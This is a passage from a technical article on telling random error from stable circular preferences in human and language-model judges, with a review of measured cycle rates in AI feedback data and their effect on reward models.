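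For human annotators with six or seven responses per prompt, a simpler approach is to treat the prompts as a sample and use the variation between them. Suppose an annotator's eight prompts, with six responses each, have 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3 and 4 circular triads. The mean is 2 and the standard deviation is 1.3, so a 95% interval based on the t-distribution is about 2 ± 1.1 circular triads per prompt, or 0.75 ± 0.14 in terms of ζ. The interval is rough with only eight prompts, and it assumes that they are a random sample of the prompts the developer cares about. It doesn't assume that the annotator chooses at random or that the responses are equally good.

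## Telling random error from stable intransitive preference

An annotator who chooses by coin toss and one with firm circular preferences can have the same cycle rate, so one pass of comparisons can't tell them apart. With six responses to each of eight prompts, both might produce 40 circular triads. In a second pass, the coin tosser would repeat only about five of those triads in the same direction, while the annotator with firm preferences would repeat all 40.

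### What error alone would produce

Most judges fall between these two, so an auditor needs to know how many cycles to expect from error. Suppose a judge has a ranking in mind but picks the wrong item in each pair with independent probability e. When shown the same pair twice, the judge reverses the first choice if exactly one of the two choices is an error, which has probability 2e(1 − e). If the ranking is A, B, C, a cycle appears when the judge errs only on the pair A and C, or only on the other two pairs. The probability of a cycle is e(1 − e)² + e²(1 − e) = e(1 − e), so the cycle rate should be half the reversal rate.

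A judge who reverses 18% of choices between two passes has an error rate of 10%. If the judge's preferences are transitive, errors at that rate should produce circles in 9% of triples in each pass, but the same circle would appear in both passes in only 0.7% of triples. If the judge's preferences among three items really formed a circle, that circle would appear in both passes 53% of the time at the same error rate.

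This calculation assumes that every pair has the same error rate. It also treats every reversal as an error, although the judge may have changed their mind. Much of the dispute about human intransitivity is over how to tell errors from changes of mind.

### Tversky's gambles

The best-known experiment, in Tversky's 1969 paper, used five gambles in which a bigger prize came with a smaller chance of winning. Regenwetter and colleagues give equivalents in 2007 dollars, running from a 7/24 chance of $28.00 to an 11/24 chance of $22.40. From each gamble to the next, the prize falls by $1.40 and the chance of winning rises by 1/24. Someone who ignores a difference of 1/24 will choose the bigger prize when comparing neighbouring gambles, but may prefer the better odds when comparing the first gamble with the last.

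Eight people made each of the ten comparisons 20 times, with other gambles in between so that they wouldn't remember their earlier choices. Tversky had selected the eight from 18 volunteers because they seemed prone to circular choices in a preliminary task. The experiment could therefore show that such people exist, but not how common they are.

Tversky counted a person as preferring one gamble to another if they chose it more than half the time. He then tested whether these preferences were transitive, a condition called weak stochastic transitivity. Some people's preferences formed circles, and he concluded that individuals could behave intransitively.

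However, majority choices easily form circles by chance when a person is close to indifferent. If someone has no preference among three gambles and compares each pair 21 times, the majorities form a circle 25% of the time, the same rate as for single choices. Iverson and Falmagne reanalysed Tversky's data in 1985 with a test that handles such borderline cases correctly, and only one of the violations remained significant. Regenwetter and colleagues found more than 600 citations of Tversky's paper over 20 years, but fewer than 25 of the reanalysis.

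### Rankings that change

Regenwetter and colleagues also argue that even a real circle in someone's majority choices doesn't show intransitive preferences. They imagine a student who offers his adviser a choice of two meeting places three times a week. She picks the alumni centre over the business library in 20 out of 30 cases, the library over the coffee shop in 20 out of 30, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre in 20 out of 30. This violates weak stochastic transitivity. But she always picks the place nearest to where she has just taught, and she teaches next to a different one on Mondays, Wednesdays and Fridays. Like the person whose ranking of the jumper answers depended on their mood, she follows a ranking every time, but the ranking changes with the day.

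They therefore model a person as a mixture of rankings. On each occasion, the person has one ranking in mind and follows it without error. The probability of choosing x over y, written P(xy), is the total probability of the rankings that put x above y.

Any mixture is allowed, but this still limits the choice probabilities. The rankings that put x above y and also y above z must have a total probability of at least P(xy) + P(yz) − 1. All of them put x above z, so P(xz) must be at least as large. Rearranging gives the triangle inequality:

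P(xy) + P(yz) − P(xz) ≤ 1

For Jim's adviser, the left-hand side is 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1, so her choices barely satisfy the triangle inequality, although they violate weak stochastic transitivity. Another student, Bob, has an adviser who picks A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time, and A over C 70% of the time. These choices satisfy weak stochastic transitivity but violate the triangle inequality, because 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 = 1.1. If Bob's adviser were following a mixture of rankings, he would pick A over C at least 80% of the time.

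Applied in both directions around the circle, the inequality requires P(xy) + P(yz) + P(zx) to lie between 1 and 2. With up to five items, the choices fit some mixture of rankings exactly when every triple meets this condition. With six or more, the choices can meet it for every triple and still not fit any mixture.

Regenwetter and colleagues reanalyzed Tversky's data and found that six of the eight people broke at least one inequality, but only one did so significantly (p = 0.01), with another borderline at p = 0.05. They also tested 107 data sets from groups of people and found four significant violations, fewer than the about five that a 5% test would produce by chance. The group results are weaker evidence because people with opposite circular preferences can cancel each other out in the totals.

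Their own experiment avoided both this problem and Tversky's selection of participants. Eighteen students made each comparison 20 times for three sets of five gambles, which gave 54 data sets. Twenty-three of these fitted a mixture of rankings perfectly, and only two violated the model significantly. Chance would produce about that many violations, but both came from the same person and had p-values below 0.01, which looks less like an accident. In simulations with the same number of choices, the test detected violations 77% of the time on average.

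Counting circular triads wouldn't have distinguished this person from the others. Their two data sets contained 29 and 46 circular triads over 20 passes, but 12 of the data sets without a significant violation also contained more than 29. A mixture of rankings fitted six of those 12 perfectly.

### Separating errors from changes of mind

Birnbaum (2021), in *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals*, argues that neither weak stochastic transitivity nor the triangle inequality can distinguish random error from stable intransitive preference. Suppose someone always ranks A above B and B above C, but mistakenly picks the lower-ranked item in 10% of choices between A and B, 10% between B and C, and 30% between A and C. These errors produce the same percentages as Bob's adviser, so a person with one fixed ranking can violate the triangle inequality through error alone. Such errors would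 be unusual, but the percentages don't rule them out.

The tests can also miss circular preferences. Suppose someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A a third of the time, has the opposite circle a third of the time, and follows the ranking A, B, C the rest of the time. They pick A over B, B over C and A over C, each two-thirds of the time. These choices pass both tests, although the person's preferences are circular two-thirds of the time.

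Birnbaum separates random error from stable intransitive preference by looking at which choices occur together. In his true-and-error model, a person makes every comparison twice in a short session. Preferences are assumed to stay fixed during the session, so any disagreement between the two choices comes from error. Differences between sessions can come from errors or from real changes in preference.

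Three pairs allow eight patterns of choices, two of them circular, so making each comparison twice gives 64 possible results per session. In the model, how often each result occurs depends on an error rate for each pair and the share of sessions in which the person's true preferences follow each of the eight patterns. To test transitivity, Birnbaum sets the shares of the two circular patterns to zero and checks whether the model fits significantly worse.

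He tried this with four of the three-gamble sets that Butler and Pogrebna had designed to provoke circles. Twenty-four students each made every comparison 60 times over 30 online sessions. He left out two who contradicted themselves about half the time within sessions. Of the other 22, seven showed significant evidence of circular preferences for at least part of the study.

The individual records are more convincing than the total. One student chose in the same circle on 110 of 120 occasions for two of the sets, and followed a consistent ranking on 113 of 120 occasions for the other two. Random error or a shifting mood are unlikely to produce that pattern. Another student began with mostly transitive choices but always chose in the same circle for all four sets in the last eight sessions. Yet this student's overall percentages satisfy the triangle inequality for every set. For one set, the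 sum round the circle is 0.45 + 1.00 + 0.33 = 1.78, well within the limits.

Students in the study finished all 30 sessions within two hours, or about four minutes per session, so they could have remembered and repeated earlier slips, making them look like true preferences. The model also fitted three of the 22 students poorly, including the one whose choices became circular near the end. For 20 of the 22 students, the most common pattern of choices was a ranking, so the results don't suggest that most people have circular preferences.

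### Using response times

Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2023) use response times to separate preference from noise in *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*. They assume that a person feels a pull towards one option at each choice, that the strength of this pull varies, and that stronger pulls produce faster choices. They define the person's preference as the direction of the average pull.

Under this definition, a judge can choose A more often than B and still prefer B. Suppose a judge picks A in 14 of 20 choices. If those 14 choices came from pulls of strength 1 towards A and the other six from pulls of strength 3 towards B, the totals are 14 for A and 18 for B, so the judge prefers B on average. The stronger pulls would also make the choices of B faster. The method therefore identifies a preference for A only if the judge made at least as many choices of A as of B within every possible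 time limit. If the fastest of these 20 choices was for B, the method leaves the pair undecided.

They applied it to two earlier experiments in which 60 and 30 people chose repeatedly between simple lotteries. Among the cycles of lotteries for which the method produced a result for every pair, an average of 19% per person in one experiment and 14% in the other showed circular preferences. In these circles, people often accepted a slightly smaller prize for a slightly better chance of winning several times in a row, then accepted a much smaller chance for a much bigger prize, which took them back to the lottery they started with. A judge who ignores small differences would choose the same way.

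Alós-Ferrer and colleagues argue that no transitive preferences can explain these results, even if the preferences change over time and noise affects each pair differently. Their argument depends on response times reflecting the strength of preference. Suppose Jim's adviser always takes exactly one second to name the nearest place. Her majority choices would then be ahead at every time limit, and the method would classify her preferences as circular even though she follows a ranking every time.

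The proof also applies to a person's true choice probabilities and response times, but the experiments recorded at most 48 choices per pair, so some of the circles may be due to chance. The method also left many cases undecided, confirming only 19% of the violations of weak stochastic transitivity in the first experiment and 40% in the second.

Response times would probably be less useful for annotators comparing chatbot answers, because they would depend so heavily on how long the answers are.

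### Where the researchers disagree

The researchers mean different things by a preference, so they draw different conclusions from the same percentages:

| Approach | What counts as a preference | Jim's adviser | Bob's adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tversky | Whatever the person chooses more than half the time | Circular | Transitive |
| Regenwetter and colleagues | The ranking that the person has in mind at that moment | Transitive | No mixture of rankings fits |
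| Birnbaum | The pattern behind the person's choices during a short session | Transitive if each day's choices follow a ranking | Possibly one ranking with errors |
| Alós-Ferrer and colleagues | The direction of the average pull | Depends on response times | No circle, because the majorities form none |

Regenwetter and Birnbaum also disagree about whether choices are independent over time. Regenwetter and colleagues' statistical test assumes that they are, as if the person drew a new ranking at random before each choice. Birnbaum expects people to choose more consistently within a few minutes than over a longer period. In his experiment, 21 of the 22 students reversed more choices between sessions that were further apart, and 14 showed evidence of changing preferences. He also reports violations of independence in Regenwetter and colleagues' own data. Regenwetter and other researchers dispute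 this.

Birnbaum has the better evidence on independence, but this doesn't refute the idea that Jim's adviser illustrates. People whose preferences last for a while and then change are shifting between states, just as she does. The triangle inequality still applies to their long-run percentages, provided that each of a person's rankings comes up as often for one pair as for the other two. But without independence, it is harder to calculate whether a violation is due to chance.

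An auditor should choose the definition based on how the developer will use the data. A reward model trained on pooled choices learns from the overall percentages, so a circle in those percentages is a problem even if the annotator followed some ranking each time. To judge whether better instructions would remove the circle, an auditor needs to know which rankings the annotator was using.

### Language models with several rankings

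Independence is less of a problem with language models, because each comparison can start a new conversation. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* tested whether seven models' choices could come from a single ranking with noise. The models judged which of two jokes was funnier, which of two people a driverless car should sacrifice, which of two US cities had more people, and which of two isotopes had the longer half-life. Each task covered all 1,225 pairs of 50 items, with four versions of the prompt and both orders of presentation.

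The researchers used a measure based on strong stochastic transitivity. They ordered the items by Borda score, which is an item's average probability of being chosen over the others. For each triple, they calculated a deficit, which is how far the probability of picking the top item over the bottom one falls below the larger of the other two probabilities (top over middle and middle over bottom), or zero if there is no shortfall. If the model picks A over B with probability 0.70, B over C with 0.80 and A over C with 0.60, the deficit is 0.80 − 0.60 = 0.20. They averaged the deficits over all the triples.

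Some deficit will appear by chance even if a model has a single ranking. To estimate how much, researchers assumed that each choice probability depends only on the gap between the two Borda scores and never falls as the gap widens. They fitted a curve of this kind to the choices and used it to simulate 1,000 data sets. The observed deficits were significantly larger than the simulated ones in nearly every case. This held even when they analysed each prompt and order separately, so pooling different prompts can't explain the result.

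The size of the excess varied greatly, however. With the prompt and order fixed, it was typically 0.09 for OLMo 3 7B on the driverless-car dilemmas but 0.0002 for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations. With so many comparisons, even a trivial excess can be statistically significant.

A deficit can also occur without a circle, since 0.70, 0.80 and 0.60 all favour the ranking A, B, C. A deficit is evidence against a single set of scores with the same kind of independent noise for every item, as Bradley–Terry assumes. It doesn't rule out a single ranking with unusually high error rates for some pairs, such as the one that could explain Bob's adviser.

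The researchers propose that a language model has several rankings and draws one for each choice. Their mixture model allows up to five sets of Bradley–Terry scores, each with its own weight and probability of choosing between the two options at random instead. To test it, they held out a fifth of the pairs at a time and predicted the choices on those pairs from the rest. The mixture predicted at least as well as a single set of scores in most cases, with the largest gains on the half-lives and the driverless-car dilemmas.

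For comparison, they fitted the same model to human votes on the driverless-car dilemmas. The largest component, with 59% of the weight, tended to favour saving children and pregnant women. Another, with 26%, favoured saving doctors, executives and others of high status instead. The remaining 15% followed no clear pattern. The researchers summarise such weights as an effective number of rankings, which is 2.57 here and would be 3 if the weights were equal. Because the votes came from many people, these components could reflect different people's views, so they aren't evidence that any individual shifts between rankings.

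Among the language models, the effective number of rankings on these dilemmas ranged from 1.00 for Gemma 4 31B to 4.89 for DeepSeek-R1 14B. The higher figures are uncertain because, in simulations, the method recovered up to four rankings well but did worse with five, and it did poorly when most choices were coin tosses. Four of the 29 fits also produced warnings that the calculation hadn't converged properly, including the fit for OLMo 3 7B on jokes, which gave 3.49 rankings.

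Switching between several rankings can't be the whole explanation either. For eight of the 28 combinations of model and task, the fitted mixture contained only one ranking, even though the earlier test had rejected a single ranking with independent noise. These included OLMo 3 7B on half-lives, which had one of the largest excess deficits. The researchers also didn't compare their mixture with a model that allows circular preferences. Their results show that several rankings often predict a language model's choices better than one, but not that every circle comes from switching between rankings.

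### A decision procedure

An auditor can begin by running through all the pairs twice, swapping the positions the second time, and comparing the cycle rate with half the reversal rate. If the two are about equal, the simplest explanation is error around a ranking. If there are many reversals but few cycles, the judge probably used a different ranking in each pass. If there are many more cycles than expected and the same ones recur, the preferences may really be circular.

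Triples that form the same circle twice deserve a closer look. The judge can compare each of their three pairs twice in each of ten sittings, which gives 20 choices per pair. The auditor should leave out the original choices, since they were the reason for picking these triples. Here is what three kinds of judge would produce on average:

| | One ranking, 20% errors | Three rankings, one drawn per sitting | One circle, 10% errors |
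|---|---|---|---|
| A over B, B over C, C over A | 80%, 80%, 20% | 67% each | 90% each |
| Sum round the circle | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.7 |
| Choices reversed within a sitting | 32% | 0% | 18% |
| Choices reversed between sittings | 32% | 44% | 18% |
| Passes that form a circle | 16% | 0% | 73% |
| Same circle twice in one sitting | 2% | 0% | 53% |

The strongest sign of a stable circle is that all three majorities follow it and the sum is above 2. A judge who only shifts between rankings can't push the sum above 2. Errors can, as in the case of Bob's adviser (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.3 = 2.1), but his majorities don't form a circle. When all three majorities do follow the circle, error rates below 50% pull the percentages towards one half, which lowers the sum. So errors and shifting rankings together can't produce this result in the long run, as long as the error rate for each pair is the same whichever item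 the judge prefers at the time.

Even with 20 choices per pair, a circle could still arise by chance. A reasonable rule is to require at least 15 of the 20 choices on every pair, and at least 47 of the 60 overall, to follow the circle. If the choices are independent, a judge without a stable circle would pass less than 5% of the time. A judge who follows each link of the circle 90% of the time would pass about 97% of the time, but one who follows each link 80% of the time would pass only about half the time. An auditor who tests many triples should set higher minimums, because some triples will pass by chance.

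If a triple fails this test, the auditor can look at each sitting separately. Choices that agree within each sitting but follow different rankings on different days suggest a shifting criterion, and asking the judge what mattered each time may reveal it. If the choices disagree within sittings, error explains at least part of the failure. If the same circle appears twice in each of several sittings but not in others, the judge may have circular preferences only some of the time, like the student whose choices became circular near the end of Birnbaum's study.

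A language model that starts a new conversation each time has no sittings to compare. The auditor can still apply the 20-choice rule with a fixed prompt and balanced positions, then repeat it with other wordings. A circle that appears with only one wording may depend more on the prompt than on the responses.

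## How much intransitivity has been measured in feedback used for AI

Most published figures for language-model judges correspond to cycle rates between about 0.2% and 5%, well below the 25% expected from random choice. A few are as high as 15%, but those may have been counted differently. The evidence on human annotators is mostly about whether they repeat their answers, not whether those answers form cycles.

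### Human annotators

The largest public datasets of human feedback can't be used to measure how often preferences form cycles, because they have only one pair per prompt or take their pairs from rankings or scores. The circular preferences built from UltraFeedback's ratings don't show how often annotators choose in cycles, because no annotator made those choices.

Ghafouri and colleagues tested whether annotators answer the same question consistently, using two datasets of ratings from 0 to 100. In PRISM, they found 683 cases where the same annotator had rated two nearly identical exchanges. The two ratings differed by at least 15 points in 20% of these cases. In PluriHarms, 100 annotators rated how harmful various requests were, and three pairs of requests asked for the same thing in different words. In 17% of the 281 cases where an annotator rated both requests in a pair, the ratings differed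 by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version.

This inconsistency affects the labels. The more consistent half of the PluriHarms annotators rated requests 13.2 points more harmful on average than the other half. Leaving out the most inconsistent annotators flipped the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Removing annotators at random would also flip some close majorities, so inconsistency probably doesn't account for all of these flips. Part of the 13.2-point gap may also be an artifact of the rating scale, since an annotator who rates nearly everything at 100 has a high average and almost no room to be inconsistent.

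These figures measure inconsistency, not cycles. Ratings on a single scale can't form a cycle, however much they change from one day to the next. An inconsistent annotator might well produce cycles when comparing pairs, but how often would depend on how close the responses were. The 16% is a rough guess calculated from ten people's repeated comparisons, not a count of cycles.

### Two judges on AlpacaEval

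Language models now supply much of the feedback that human annotators used to give, and they can compare every pair without fatigue. The AlpacaEval benchmark ranks chatbots by having a language model compare each chatbot's answers to 805 prompts with those of one fixed baseline chatbot.

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested whether the judge's preferences are transitive enough for this to work. They used GPT-4-Turbo and the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo as judges, and measured each judge's preference as the probability it gave to picking one response over the other. They showed every pair twice in each order and averaged the four results.

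Their first measure is the percentage of prompts on which a judge's preferences among three chatbots are non-transitive. It treats an average between 0.475 and 0.525 as a tie, and counts 14 of the 27 possible combinations of wins, ties and losses as non-transitive. Only two of the 14 are circles. (Two others in the printed list are consistent, but this looks like a misprint, since counting them would give much higher percentages.)

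If the judge's preference is 0.52 for A over B, 0.52 for B over C and 0.54 for A over C, the numbers fit the Bradley–Terry model almost exactly. The measure still counts them as non-transitive, because it treats 0.52 as a tie and 0.54 as a win, so A ties with B and B ties with C, but A beats C. A judge who picked a win, a tie or a loss at random would be non-transitive on 52% of triples by this measure, so its percentages can't be compared with the 25% that random choices give for circular triads.

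Xu and colleagues also report the percentages without the tie zone. Exact ties are then rare, so nearly every case counted is a circle:

| Chatbots compared | GPT-4-Turbo, with ties | GPT-4-Turbo, without ties | GPT-3.5-Turbo, with ties | GPT-3.5-Turbo, without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three far apart | 4.0% | 0.2% | 21.4% | 1.1% |
| One ahead of two close ones | 6.0% | 1.2% | 22.5% | 0.2% |
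| Two close ones ahead of the third | 4.0% | 1.0% | 22.9% | 1.9% |
| All three close | 8.4% | 2.9% | 20.9% | 2.0% |

For GPT-4-Turbo, circles occur on 2 of the 805 prompts when the chatbots are far apart and on 23 when all three are close. We'd expect this increase if circles come mainly from errors in comparing items of nearly equal merit. GPT-3.5-Turbo shows no such pattern.

The second measure uses the strength of each preference. It predicts each of the three preferences from the other two with the Bradley–Terry formula, then averages the distances between the predictions and the judge's actual preferences. A judge whose preferences fit the formula perfectly scores 0. GPT-4-Turbo scored between 0.11 and 0.14, again highest when all three chatbots were close. GPT-3.5-Turbo scored about 0.26 throughout.

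Xu and colleagues conclude that the weaker judge is less transitive. This holds for the second measure and for the percentages with ties, but not clearly for circular triads. Position bias seems to explain the difference. On more than 96% of prompts, GPT-3.5-Turbo reversed at least one of its three preferences when the responses swapped places. Averaging the two orders left many of its preferences close to 0.5, which produces many ties. Xu and colleagues suggest that other fixed biases, such as a bias toward longer answers, then decide these close preferences in a consistent way. Such a judge produces few circular triads, but its ranking is not very useful.

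Position also matters for GPT-4-Turbo. When the three chatbots were close, all three of its preferences survived the swap on only 217 of the 805 prompts. Those prompts produced just one of the 23 circles, and each of the other 22 included at least one preference that depended on the order. Xu and colleagues argue that position bias isn't the only cause of non-transitivity because some remains among the prompts that survive the swap, but for this set of chatbots the evidence is a single prompt. But requiring preferences to survive the swap also removes most of the close calls, where a judge who weighs several attributes could have real circles too.

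Telling the judge to reason before answering had a mixed effect. With the three close chatbots, the number of prompts on which all three preferences stayed the same after the swap rose from 217 to 301, but the number of non-transitive cases without the tie zone also rose, from 23 to 47. Giving the judge a checklist of criteria instead left the number of non-transitive cases at 23.

### Rankings that depend on the baseline

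Circles on individual prompts needn't produce circles in overall win rates. Xu and colleagues compared 20 chatbots with one another, using GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, and found no circles in the win rates. They found one when they called the judge only once per comparison, with the two answers in random order. Qwen1.5-72B beat Yi-34B, which beat Claude 3 Opus, which beat Qwen1.5-72B.

Even without circles, the choice of baseline changed the ranking. Xu and colleagues ranked the 20 chatbots 20 times, using each one as the baseline in turn. Only 20% of the chatbots had the same rank every time, and pairs of rankings agreed on 61% of positions on average.

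A ranking can depend on the choice of baseline even when there are no circles, because ranking by a baseline requires a stricter condition, strong stochastic transitivity. Under this condition, if A wins at least half the time against B, A also does at least as well as B against every other chatbot, so every baseline puts them in the same order. The win rates with GPT-4-Turbo as judge broke the condition slightly. GPT-4-Turbo's own answers had a win rate of 0.50 against GPT-4o's, but against Claude 3 Opus's answers, GPT-4-Turbo's had a win rate of 0.72 and GPT-4o's had 0.68.

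Some of the disagreement between the rankings must also be due to chance. A win rate based on 805 prompts has a standard error of up to 1.8 percentage points, and the win rates of several chatbots differ by less than that. Even a judge whose preferences followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly would produce somewhat different rankings with different baselines.

Xu and colleagues recommend comparing every chatbot with every other and fitting Bradley–Terry scores to the results. With a correction for answer length, this raised the Kendall correlation with Chatbot Arena's human ranking from 82.1% to 86.3%. Among the 190 pairs that 20 chatbots form, the number ordered differently from the human ranking fell from 17 to 13. This gain is small, and adding a new chatbot to 19 others takes 19 times as many comparisons as testing it against a single baseline. Xu and colleagues also describe a version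 that needs fewer comparisons because it chooses opponents of similar strength, and it does nearly as well.

### Long answers

Jahan and colleagues counted circular triads directly, using questions that call for long answers. They asked each model to judge every pair three times and took the majority choice. GPT-4o's choices were circular in 4.7% of triples, Llama 4 Scout's in 12.2% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's in 15.3%.

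The three judges agreed with human preferences between 68% and 69% of the time, even though one produced three times as many circles as another.

It isn't clear how far these rates are from random choice, because Jahan and colleagues don't give the number of triples or say whether the total includes those they class as not testable. Random choice would give a rate of 25% if the total includes them and 50% if it doesn't. If they are excluded, about two-thirds of the transitive triples are missing from the total, so a reported rate of x would correspond to a true cycle rate of x/(3 − 2x). This would reduce the three rates to about 1.6%, 4.4% and 5.7% without changing the order of the judges.

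### Groups of four responses

*Voting with the Graph* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports the Cycle Incidence Rate, the share of prompts where a judge's choices contain a cycle of any length. The prompts came from RewardBench 2, a test set in which each prompt has one good response and three worse ones. The rate ranged from 5.0% for GPT-5.2 to 8.2% for DeepSeek-V3.2 among five judges, which also included Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two Qwen3 models.

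A judge who picked at random between each pair of four responses, with no ties, would produce a cycle on 62.5% of prompts, because only 37.5% of the possible sets of choices fit a ranking. A rate of 5% of prompts is therefore much further below chance than 5% of triples would be, since the chance rate for triples is 25%.

The Cycle Incidence Rate gives a rough estimate of the share of triples that are circular. Four responses form four triples, and a group of four that contains a cycle has one or two circular triads. (The exception, which should be rare, is a ring of four with ties between both pairs of opposite responses, which has no circular triads.) The share of circular triples is therefore between a quarter and half of the Cycle Incidence Rate. Counting triples with a tie as not circular, that is 1.3% to 2.5% for GPT-5.2 and 2.1% to 4.1% for DeepSeek-V3.2.

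Ties complicate this measure too. The judges could declare them, and did so in about 8% of comparisons. Liu and colleagues also tried different instructions for Qwen3-32B:

| Instructions | Cycle Incidence Rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| P2 | 6.7% | 85.7% |
| P3 | 5.7% | 82.0% |
| P4 | 2.3% | 76.8% |
| P5 | 6.3% | 84.2% |

Of the four sets of instructions, the one that produced the fewest cycles was also the least accurate. Liu and colleagues explain that cautious instructions lead to more ties, and a tie can't be part of a cycle.

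They treat cycles as random errors and filter them out before training. This relies on their model's assumption that every set of responses has a true ranking and that the judge departs from it at random. They acknowledge that responses with different strengths could produce real cycles. Only repeated comparisons could distinguish real cycles from random errors.

### Ranking households and patients

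Pokharel and colleagues tested judges on two tasks with higher stakes. In the housing task, the judge read two households' answers to a questionnaire and picked the more vulnerable one, defined as the one more likely to need homeless services again within two years even if it received help now. The records came from St. Louis and covered 325 single adults, 698 families and 561 young people. In the medical task, the judge decided which of two emergency patients should be seen first, using details such as vital signs and the patient's main complaint. The researchers sampled 500 patients from a Boston hospital's records.

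The judges were three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and a version of Llama 8B trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. For each dataset, the researchers sampled 40% of the pairs, estimated ζ and built a ranking. They then repeated the process with a new sample of pairs and used Kendall's τ to measure how well the two rankings agreed.

| Dataset | Llama: ζ | Llama: τ | DeepSeek: ζ | DeepSeek: τ | Qwen: ζ | Qwen: τ |
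|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young people | 0.92 | 0.923 | 0.85 | 0.887 | 0.84 | 0.925 |
| Families | 0.87 | 0.880 | 0.82 | 0.885 | 0.79 | 0.930 |
| Emergency patients | 0.90 | 0.895 | 0.84 | 0.896 | 0.82 | 0.897 |

For single adults, as in the other cases, Llama had the highest ζ (0.93) and Qwen had the highest τ. Qwen was second on ζ and DeepSeek was third (0.84). Pokharel and colleagues conclude that a developer who checks only one of the two measures could choose the wrong model.

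The advice to check both is sound, but Qwen's advantage on τ is less solid than the ranking of models suggests. Its lead is convincing only for families. It leads Llama by 0.001 for young people and 0.002 for emergency patients, and each τ comes from a single pair of runs.

τ also depends on which pairs happen to be in each sample. With 40% sampled independently in each run, only 16% of all pairs appear in both. Pokharel and colleagues showed the effect in a simulation with 30 items, drawing repeated samples from the same simulated choices. The average τ was about 0.55 with 20% of the pairs and reached 1 with all of them, while the estimate of ζ stayed near 0.86 on average. A low τ may therefore mean that the developer needs more comparisons and not a better judge. They suggest comparing every pair among 30 items first and collecting more only if ζ is acceptable.

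Some of the circles may also come from errors in reading the models' answers. The small models sometimes chose one case and then argued for the other, so the researchers used a second model to extract the final decision. According to the printed instructions for the housing task, they asked this second model which household should get transitional housing, but the judge had answered a question about vulnerability.

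### Does the cycle rate fall as the set grows?

Pokharel and colleagues found that the cycle rate stayed about level as the number of items, n, grew. They contrast this with a Bradley–Terry model in which each item's score is a fixed step β above the next. In that model, the cycle rate falls roughly as 1/n². A circle needs at least one upset, and upsets are likely only between items with close scores. Adding items doesn't give each item more close neighbours, except near the ends of the scale, so the number of circles grows roughly in proportion to n, while the number of triples grows with n³.

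The cycle rate falls steeply as the number of items grows. With β = 0.3, the judge picks the better of two neighbours 57% of the time, and the cycle rate is about 3.9% for 30 items but only about 0.05% for 300. Pokharel and colleagues conclude that the language models' errors don't have the structure that the Bradley–Terry model assumes, in which items far apart are easy to distinguish.

However, the comparison isn't fair, because they varied the number of items by taking random subsets of each dataset, from 10% of the items upwards. Every triple is equally likely to end up in a random subset, so the expected cycle rate is the same for every subset size, for any judge. If they had taken random sets of 30 items from the 300 in the Bradley–Terry example, the average cycle rate would also have been 0.05%.

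The Bradley–Terry example behaves differently because its new items extend the scale. With 30 items, the best is 29 steps above the worst, and with 300 it is 299 steps above. Adding households from the same city instead puts more households into the same range of vulnerability. If scores are spread evenly over a range of about 11 points, a Bradley–Terry judge produces circles in about 3% of triples, whether there are 30 households or 600. That rate is within the range that the three language models produced.

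So the level cycle rate is not evidence against the Bradley–Terry model. A better test would fit Bradley–Terry scores to the judge's choices, calculate how many cycles those scores predict, and compare that with the number observed. It would also help to check whether the cycles occur mainly among households with similar scores. The level rate does support the practical advice, because it means a small random sample can estimate the rate for the whole set.

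### The rates on one scale

For a very large set of items, ζ is close to 1 − 4r. The table uses this formula to put the studies on one scale, where random choice would give 0. For Xu and colleagues, it uses the percentages without ties. For Pokharel and colleagues, it calculates the cycle rate from the published ζ.

| Judge | Study | Cycle rate (r) | ζ for a very large set |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Xu and colleagues | 0.2–2.0% | 0.92–0.99 |
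| GPT-4-Turbo | Xu and colleagues | 0.2–2.9% | 0.89–0.99 |
| GPT-5.2 | Liu and colleagues | 1.3–2.5% | 0.90–0.95 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Liu and colleagues | 2.1–4.1% | 0.84–0.92 |
| Llama 3 8B | Pokharel and colleagues | 1.8–3.3% | 0.87–0.93 |
| DeepSeek-R1 version of Llama 8B | Pokharel and colleagues | 3.7–4.6% | 0.82–0.85 |
| Qwen2.5 7B (without single adults) | Pokharel and colleagues | 4.0–5.2% | 0.79–0.84 |
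| GPT-4o | Jahan and colleagues | 4.7%, or 1.6% if they left out untestable triples | 0.81, or 0.94 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Jahan and colleagues | 12.2%, or 4.4% | 0.51, or 0.82 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Jahan and colleagues | 15.3%, or 5.7% | 0.39, or 0.77 |

All the judges in the table have rates well below the rate for random choice, but these rates can't be used to rank judges from different studies. GPT-3.5-Turbo has some of the lowest rates, although it is one of the weakest models. Part of the reason is that Xu and colleagues averaged four calls for each pair, which removes much of the noise, whereas Pokharel and colleagues used one call in a random order. For GPT-4-Turbo, Xu and colleagues found that using both orders instead of a random one reduced non-transitive cases by 17% to 44%.

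The items also differ in how easy they are to compare. In RewardBench 2, every prompt has one response that is meant to be clearly best, so three of the four triples in each group contain at least two comparisons that should be easy. Comparing two households with similar problems may be much harder.

Pokharel and colleagues' review of earlier work concludes that intransitivity is common, varies between models and tasks, and is worse with weaker judges. The figures in this section support the first two points better than the third. None of these studies tested a judge newer than GPT-5.2, so the figures don't cover the latest models.

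## What a reward model does with cyclic preferences

A reward model can't reproduce cyclic preferences, so it has to get some of the comparisons wrong. Which ones it gets wrong depends partly on how often each pair appears in the training data, which may be unrelated to anyone's preferences.

### A circle at 70%

Annotators' preferences are cyclic if, for example, they pick response A over B, B over C and C over A, each 70% of the time. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model to these comparisons means finding the scores that give the lowest average loss. The loss on one comparison is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the annotator's choice.

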